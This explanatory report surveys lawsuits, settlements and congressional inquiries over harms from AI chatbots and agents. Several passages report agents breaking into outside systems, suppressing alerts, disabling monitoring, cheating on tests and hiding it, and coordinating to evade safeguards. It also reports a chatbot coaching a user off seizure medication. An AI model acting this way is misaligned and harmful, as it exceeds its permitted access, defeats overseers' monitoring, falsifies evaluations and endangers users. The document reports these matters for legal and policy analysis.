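Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports. Prosecutors had read the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people and shooting six others at Florida State University. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

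Criminal charges would be much harder to prove than the civil claims. Helping someone commit a crime generally requires an intention to help, and it isn't obvious whose intention would count when a chatbot answers a question. In September Uthmeier called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, which suggests he is not confident that existing law is enough.

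### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia coordinated their suits, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in them. But each state sued in its own courts, so eight judges could rule differently on the same conduct. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for a federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

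The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety it did not deliver. They cite the company's advertising, its non-profit origins, its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The pledge may be the easiest to test, because OpenAI's records should show how much computing power each team received. A court would still have to decide whether the pledge mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

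The claims about emotional design and children's data resemble Florida's. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Nebraska cites a state law on designing online services for children. Such laws can help a state because they spell out some of a company's duties, which leaves less to argue about than a word like "unfair" does.

Iowa also has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Other states cite the Hugging Face break-in too, but Iowa asks the court to judge the testing itself. This may be difficult under consumer law, since OpenAI sells nothing when it runs an internal test. If the count succeeds, though, a state could act against dangerous testing before a consumer is hurt.

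All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. Free Press Journal reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes this request only to Arkansas, which also wants to restrict advanced testing. An order about "human values" could fail for vagueness, as the FTC's order against LabMD did. An order to verify users' ages or disclose known risks would be much more practical.

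OpenAI has responded by citing its parental controls, its protections for teenagers and reminders that discourage long sessions. It has also backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law that could require some design changes, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. On agents, it repeated that it had found nothing close to the July incident. These responses do not directly answer the allegation that its earlier promises were misleading, because better protections in August do not show that an advertisement from the previous year was true.

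States also differ from the FTC in using private law firms for some investigations. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, sought approval to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI for a contingent fee, paid only if the state recovers money. This arrangement lets a small office take on a very rich opponent. It also gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment to a safety measure that earns it nothing, so the attorney general has to keep control of any settlement.

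### California, Texas and Oregon

California's suit of 16 November concerns agents rather than conversations with users. The Associated Press reported that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or other shared rights. The theory suits this case because it can cover harm to people who never bought anything from the company. But courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make former lead-paint manufacturers pay for removing old paint from homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson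 & Johnson, saying that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta therefore has more favorable precedent in California than some other attorneys general have in their states, though he still has to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public as a whole.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October over harmful advice and features that the state says are addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion on 17 November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

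The details of Oregon's demand come from a less reliable source, Freedom Bunker's repost *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). It reports that the state wants at least $2.035 billion for negligence and public nuisance, plus penalties, and that the state based the sum on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it. Oregon has roughly 800,000 children, so the demand comes to about $2,500 per child, including those who have never used ChatGPT. Oregon would need to explain how a child who only had access to ChatGPT has cost the state money.

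The complaint's evidence about current safeguards is more useful. Oregon cites a Common Sense Media test in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no source of help in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. Because these were test prompts, the result doesn't show how often real teenagers get such answers, but it is evidence against any claim by OpenAI that its August product solved the problem.

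### British Columbia, and where the cases stand

British Columbia's suit concerns OpenAI's failure to warn the police about a user. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent activity.

The Canadian province of British Columbia is suing in California, where it has no law enforcement powers, so its position is much like that of any other injured party. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence, providing a defective product and aiding a mass shooting. It wants an injunction and compensation, including the cost of a new school. OpenAI refused provincial officials' request for the conversations, but they can now seek them through discovery.

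Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI says it saw no sign of an imminent attack at the time, though its current rules would have required a report. The province's lawyers say one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". A call would have given the police a chance to act, but the killings came about eight months after the ban. The province will have to show what the police would have learned and what they could lawfully have done.

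OpenAI has argued that similar suits by victims' families should be heard in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much smaller. The province itself decided to sue in California, which makes that argument somewhat harder to defend.

No court had decided the merits of any of these government suits by early December 2026.

| Who sued OpenAI | Date (2026) | Court | What stands out | Source |
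|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | State | Names Altman; later asked the court to halt new models | Florida Attorney General's Office |
| British Columbia | 21 September | Federal, in San Francisco | Failure to warn police | Narcity |
| Eight states | 14 October | Eight separate state courts | Shared text; Iowa's count on agents | Bernard and Hendrix |
| Texas | October | State | Names Altman | Law360 |
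| California | 16 November | State | Agent testing; OpenAI's profits | Associated Press |
| Oregon | 17 November | State | At least $2.035 billion | Freedom Bunker |

### The Meta case

The states suing OpenAI are largely following their case against Meta, which took almost five years. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. In one, Meta's researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this referred to girls who already had such problems. That November a bipartisan group of attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California, and other states sued in their own courts.

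The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden what it knew about the risks. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13, who got around Meta's age limit by entering false birth dates. Meta denied the allegations.

The trial began in Oakland in August 2026, and TPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the testimony. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, said internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly admitted. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it as a safety measure although very few teenagers used it.

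Meta settled in the trial's second week. It agreed to

- limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent changes these settings;
- stop showing how many likes minors' posts receive, and ban cosmetic-surgery filters for minors;
- offer young users a feed that an algorithm has not personalised;
- admit an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general;
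- stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and part of the money will go to services such as youth mental health programmes. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the payments rise and Meta's two-hour limit falls to one hour. This arrangement protects Meta from losing too many teenagers to less restricted competitors.

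The Associated Press, in an article for Fortune, put the settlement at $18 billion, but "up to $17 billion" is the better description because TPR's report explains the payment terms in more detail. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general, including some from territories and the District of Columbia, while California's office says the settlement resolves the cases and claims of 51. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours, making its terms binding, but she did not decide whether the allegations were true.

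If Meta pays the full amount in equal instalments, it will owe $1.7 billion a year. That is roughly ten days' profit at the rate of its most recent quarter, when it made about $16 billion. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the sum "hardly a body blow". The design changes may well matter more to teenagers than the money, and Engstrom noted that some of them would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

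### What carries over to OpenAI

The legal theories from the Meta case carry over easily, since the states again allege false assurances, design that keeps children engaged, and unlawful data collection. OpenAI may be in a weaker position than Meta in one respect, because a federal law partly protects websites from liability for what their users post, but ChatGPT generates its own answers.

Internal research is harder to replace. When the states sued Meta, they had already seen some of its studies, which Haugen had leaked. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI would be tests of how each model responded to suicidal or delusional users, experiments on whether a more agreeable chatbot keeps people talking longer, and staff discussions about whether to release a model or report a user.

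OpenAI has already given a public hint of what such records might contain. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests, including user trials, looked good. OpenAI misread a warning, which is much less damning than hiding a known harm. The 42-state subpoena covers sycophancy, so investigators may learn whether there were other warnings. For the agent claims, the equivalent evidence would be alarm records and any messages in which staff proposed stopping a test.

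The Meta settlement's age checks and limits on data collection would work much the same way for chatbots. A two-hour limit makes less sense for a student using ChatGPT to write an essay, and a night-time block could protect a suicidal teenager from harmful answers but could also cut them off from the only help available at 2 a.m. The auditor is probably the most useful part to copy, because Meta's auditor can go directly to the states, while a developer's auditor under the White House accord reports to the company's own board.

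The Meta terms would not stop a developer from testing dangerous agents, so California and Iowa would have to design their own remedy. They would also want it quickly, because OpenAI will presumably have replaced every model named in the October suits by August 2029. That is when the suits would end if they took as long as the main suit against Meta, which settled after 34 months.

The older model for both sets of suits is the 1998 tobacco settlement. Forty-six states had sought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, so they did not have to argue about whether each smoker had chosen the risk. The largest cigarette companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on their marketing and make millions of internal documents public. The states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking, but researchers still use the documents to study what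 the companies knew. A quick settlement with OpenAI could bring in money and better safeguards but leave its internal records secret, unless the states insist on publishing them.

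## Private lawsuits and proposals for developer liability

Once a lawsuit by a family or a non-profit reaches discovery, its lawyers can obtain a developer's records without waiting for an official to request them, and can pursue subjects that no agency has raised. Advocates therefore treat lawsuits partly as investigations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who thinks discovery in that case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

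A court can also act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

The public may still learn very little. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, so outsiders see them only if someone files them openly or shows them to a jury. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial can prevent even that. A plaintiff's lawyer works for the client, and a grieving family has every right to accept a settlement that keeps the documents sealed.

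### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of the private suits rely on one or more of these ideas:

- **Negligence:** the company failed to take reasonable care, and someone suffered harm as a result.
- **Defective design:** the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was practical.
- **Failure to warn:** the company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew about or should have known about.
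- **Strict liability:** the company must pay for the harm even if it was careful.

All four require causation. The plaintiff must show that the company's conduct probably contributed to the harm, and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability is particularly hard to show after a suicide, because courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the link between the death and anyone else's carelessness. They have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to look after the person.

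Statistics can rarely prove the first part in an individual case. Suppose that a chatbot multiplies its users' risk of suicide by R. If nothing else distinguishes one death from another, the probability that the chatbot caused a particular death is

(R − 1) ÷ R.

This probability exceeds 50% only if R is greater than 2. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 5%, the probability would be 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. Every family relying on the statistics alone would lose, even though the product would be causing thousands of deaths a year. Families therefore need evidence about their own cases, which the transcripts can provide.

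Two deaths on the same day can raise different questions of causation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, and the two estates sued OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside his mother's. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against her is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged him to harm himself.

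### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability for defects applies to products, so developers have good reason to argue that a chatbot is not a product. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

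In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her holding that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article by defence lawyers, describes the question as still open. That understates her decision, though it was only an early ruling by a trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it.

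Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to sycophancy, because flattery is both a result of how OpenAI trained the model and a quality of the sentences the model produces. A plaintiff will call sycophancy a design defect and OpenAI will call it expression, and both descriptions are fair.

The defendants in *Garcia* later settled, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

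### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the company relied on cases in which courts dismissed claims that media had driven young people to suicide or murder. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech.

Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", Legal Newsline reported. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she added "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind later. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

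FIRE's argument has merit, because people read a chatbot's answers for the ideas and information in them, and a government ban on chatbots criticising the president would raise a free-speech problem. But Garcia didn't need to win this argument outright. The First Amendment leaves some speech unprotected, and a court could treat an age check or a warning as a matter of product safety whatever it decides about the chatbot's answers.

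Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information "provided by another". If a user posts a message urging someone to kill himself, the law generally protects the forum that hosts it. Anyone who helps create the information counts as one of its providers, so the law probably does not protect OpenAI when ChatGPT writes such a message. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

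A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot only repeated somebody else's web page. Even so, courts in the social media cases have let plaintiffs sue over a platform's own design and failure to warn, according to Mondaq.

### From *Raine* to the coordinated cases

Other families soon followed Adam Raine's parents in suing OpenAI. The Raines claim strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

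On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 of these suits, in an order published with the plaintiffs' petition as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, but one judge manages the preparation for trial, so the parties can use the same documents and sworn interviews in every suit.

OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and the bank representing Soelberg's mother's estate opposed it. The order halted all the cases and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over, so a family that sued early may wait longer for evidence.

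The petition itself covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms and its habit of prolonging conversations. Four also argue that OpenAI was automatically negligent because it broke a law meant to protect people. The petition cites California's law against assisting a suicide, but that law covers deliberate encouragement, so these plaintiffs face the difficult question of who acted deliberately.

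In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed four questions for the coordinated court: whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, whether its design is defective, whether Section 230 protects OpenAI, and whether the First Amendment does. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In Florida, where victims of the university shooting have sued, it likewise argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

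Bernard and Hendrix report that an advocacy group and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated group. In another October suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to a doctor. She died two days after her last dose. Her parents also describe a safer design in unusually concrete terms.

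The family relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rulebook forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks, but its guidance on medical advice is less binding. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and chose to use it to protect copyright. The copyright rule is good evidence that a limit was feasible. But a ban on all advice about medicines would also stop ChatGPT from warning people not to stop their medication abruptly, so a court would have to consider a narrower rule. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

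### The Legal Advocates suit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 in apparently the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue agents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). LASST doesn't claim that it was hacked. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO he wanted "somebody" to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face.

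The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The section lets the computer's owner sue for damages, but LASST isn't the owner. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a private plaintiff to challenge a business practice that breaks another law. Plaintiffs can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which helps explain why LASST asks only for a court order and its legal fees.

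A plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Hours spent preparing the lawsuit don't count. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about dangerous technology is part of LASST's normal work.

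Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly" is a harder question. LASST cites another California law, in force since January 2026, under which a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But that law removes only one defence, and the plaintiff must still prove everything else, including knowledge. It also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is a few dozen hours of work.

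LASST's best evidence of what OpenAI knew is probably the timeline. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents had seized control of an internal software tool by 26 June, that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July, and that the company resumed the tests two days later. In *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, Atkins (2026) summarises the claim as being that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok". If discovery confirms the timeline, it would be strong evidence of carelessness. But it would not by itself show that OpenAI knew the agents would enter another organisation's servers, because the tool they had misused was internal.

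LASST could try to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. It quotes METR's finding that some agents reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Courts routinely attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but an AI agent isn't an employee. To accept the comparison, a judge would have to determine what it means for a model to know something, and would probably prefer to decide the case on other grounds.

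OpenAI says the suit has no merit but has not explained publicly which part of the legal argument it thinks fails. The order LASST wants is also open to objection, because it would largely bar OpenAI from knowingly breaking into computers, which is already illegal, though it would add the threat of contempt of court. An order setting rules for isolating tests would be more useful, but LASST would have to show why a judge should write those rules.

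Several non-profits want far more. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026), they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI, citing catastrophes that the companies' own executives have predicted. A court can order someone to stop before harm occurs, but it normally requires evidence of a specific and fairly imminent danger, and a forecast about an industry is weak evidence of one.

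### What copyright suits have already exposed

Copyright cases are the best evidence that discovery can reveal what AI developers did internally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued over the books used to train Claude. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, named the co-founder who downloaded some of them, and quoted Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". He also described how the company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw away the paper.

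Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books and scan the ones it had purchased, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The writers had lost on training, which most people thought was the main issue, and the settlement resulted from how Anthropic had acquired its copies.

A similar suit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, uncovered messages in which Meta's engineers worried about downloading pirated books on company laptops, and a memo suggesting that Zuckerberg had approved the use of a pirate library. Meta nevertheless won the main ruling on training, because the writers who sued had presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

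Disclosure also leads to more lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies in December 2025, alleging that they had used pirated books.

Discovery can intrude on the privacy of people outside the dispute. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant. Lawyers in the suicide cases may want to search for other users who received similar answers, and those conversations would be much more sensitive than requests for newspaper articles.

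### The juries in the social media cases

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial. The jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

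The New Mexico jury had reached its $375 million verdict against Meta a day earlier. The sums differ so much mainly because the Los Angeles jury was compensating one person and the New Mexico jury was penalising thousands of violations.

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award, $4.2 million, equals about 35 minutes of its profit at the recent rate. But thousands of similar claims were pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, and that prospect is why one small verdict influences settlements. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused to decide the states' joint case without a trial. Meta settled during that trial.

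The Los Angeles case also matters to chatbot plaintiffs because K.G.M. won without product-liability claims. The judge had dismissed those claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products in the relevant sense, but she allowed the negligence claims to continue. OpenAI could therefore lose a case even if it persuaded the court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

Her victory doesn't settle the causation problem for chatbots. She could tell a jury about her years of use and what it did to her, but in the suicide cases the user, who would be the most important witness, is dead.

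### Proposals to change the law

On 29 September, Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A day later he summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", Liu reported.

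The slogan and the bill describe different rules. Paying for whatever you break is strict liability, while recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. The possible standards would apply to the Hugging Face break-in roughly as follows:

| Standard | What the victim would have to show, besides damage |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | OpenAI's agents caused it |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful developer would have isolated the tests better |
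| Recklessness | OpenAI knew of a serious risk that agents would get out, and ran the tests anyway |
| Knowledge | OpenAI knew that its agents were entering, or would enter, systems without permission |

State law already allows negligence suits, so the most important question about Hawley's bill could be whether its wording adds a federal claim to the existing ones or replaces state negligence law with a recklessness test. Adding a claim would help victims, but replacing negligence law would help developers.

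Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, wants strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The law has long imposed strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, so a person who sets off a charge must pay for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully he worked. That rule would fit an internal hacking test better than product liability does, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything to Hugging Face.

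In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the argument over whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products. It would allow injured people, states and the federal government to sue over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, instead proposed protecting developers from some claims when professionals use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work.

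### The case against wider liability

Insurance is supposed to make strict liability workable. A developer buys insurance, and the insurer charges more for dangerous practices. This works for cars because insurers have data on millions of accidents. They have little data on rogue agents, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

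For the worst accidents, no developer could pay anyway. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts should therefore charge extra for small incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a type of test has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $100 billion. The expected damage that nobody would pay for is

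0.001 × $900 billion = $900 million a year.

If the same testing causes a minor break-in once every ten years, a court would have to charge the developer $9 billion for each one to make it account for the whole risk. The logic is sound, but a judge would have to rely on a probability that would look invented. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a break-in that did $1 million of damage would normally support no more than $9 million in punitive damages.

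Small developers raise a different objection, that a start-up could go bankrupt defending a claim it would eventually have won, while OpenAI can pay lawyers for years. Congress could limit strict liability to developers of the most capable models, but many start-ups build their products on those models. If a clinic's scheduling agent, running on Claude, breaks into a hospital database, the patients could still sue the start-up that configured it. By separating design from deployment, Hawley at least recognises that two companies may be at fault.

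Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are hard to fit into any of these schemes. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. If it had to pay for every misuse, it would probably stop releasing models openly, and researchers and small firms would lose access to them. A rule could excuse the developer once somebody substantially modifies the model, but removing a model's safeguards is cheap and foreseeable, so the rule would excuse the developer in many of the cases that worry people most.

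Strict liability also doesn't resolve uncertain causation, because it removes only the need to prove fault. A family would still have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide. In agent cases the logs can make causation clear if the victim knows whose agent it was, but Transluce's researchers often couldn't tell. California's courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it decades earlier and could no longer identify the manufacturer. In 1980 the state's highest court let the daughters recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Applying this to AI agents would make a careful developer pay for break-ins by a careless one's agents, so requiring agents to carry some identification would be better.

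## Hearings and inquiries by legislatures

A legislature would have to pass most of these liability proposals, and it can investigate before it decides. It can also examine conduct that breaks no existing law, for example by asking whether OpenAI should have been running its hacking tests at all.

### What a legislature can demand

A company that ignores a legislator's letter or invitation risks only bad publicity. If someone defies a subpoena from the US House or Senate, that chamber can hold the person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. Congress can also ask a federal court to order compliance. But prosecutors work for the president and can decline a referral, and lawsuits are slow, while a House subpoena expires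 when that Congress ends.

A knowingly false statement to a committee's investigation can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. A company that receives a letter with awkward questions therefore faces much less legal risk if it says little than if it lies.

The majority party controls subpoenas more tightly in the House than in the Senate. Many House committee chairs can issue them alone, while Senate committees generally need a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority also cannot convene a hearing. A chairman can shut out his own committee too. Hendrix and Jackson report that in November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with the leaders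 of the chip-maker Nvidia.

A foreign parliament has even less power over an American executive, because its summons has no force outside its territory. It can summon the company's local staff or wait for the executive to visit. Otherwise it has to rely on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the country.

### What Congress asked for and what it got

In late July, Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, first called for Altman to testify under oath. Modal Labs, which hosts other firms' software, had just said that OpenAI's model exploited a customer's vulnerable code on its platform, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*.

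On 10 August Casar and other House Democrats sent three letters. In one, they asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In the other two, they put 23 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and described a "light touch" approach to regulation, so he was unlikely to force Altman to testify.

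OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the letter in part. Rep. Greg Casar wrote in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that OpenAI's reply revealed poor isolation of its tests and flawed security practices, but he told both companies that they had failed to release the logs he wanted. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had supplied some incident logs on 31 August. Both accounts may be right, since Casar was asking for public release and OpenAI may have given the logs only to members of Congress.

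Casar was more critical of Anthropic, which he said had not fully answered most of his questions. The company did not say how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. These are good questions because Anthropic's published cases all come from tests and provide little information about the models its staff use every day. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

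Senator Josh Hawley was better placed to insist on answers because he chaired a subcommittee and belonged to the majority. In a letter of 9 September, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer them and produce documents. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity", and requested a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He cited recent warnings about the existential risk of AI in support of his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

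Two Democratic senators wrote to Altman in the same week. According to CNA, Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards, including by coordinating on public websites. Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the company's own investigation and published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline or whether either company met Casar's second deadline.

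Altman did not attend Hawley's hearing on 30 September, so the senators heard from outside witnesses. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests and conceal the cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways humans can't interpret. He replied "Minus 12 months" because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form they could not fully understand, Liu reports.

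The testimony was useful to anyone writing a law, but none of the witnesses could tell the senators what OpenAI's managers knew in June. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

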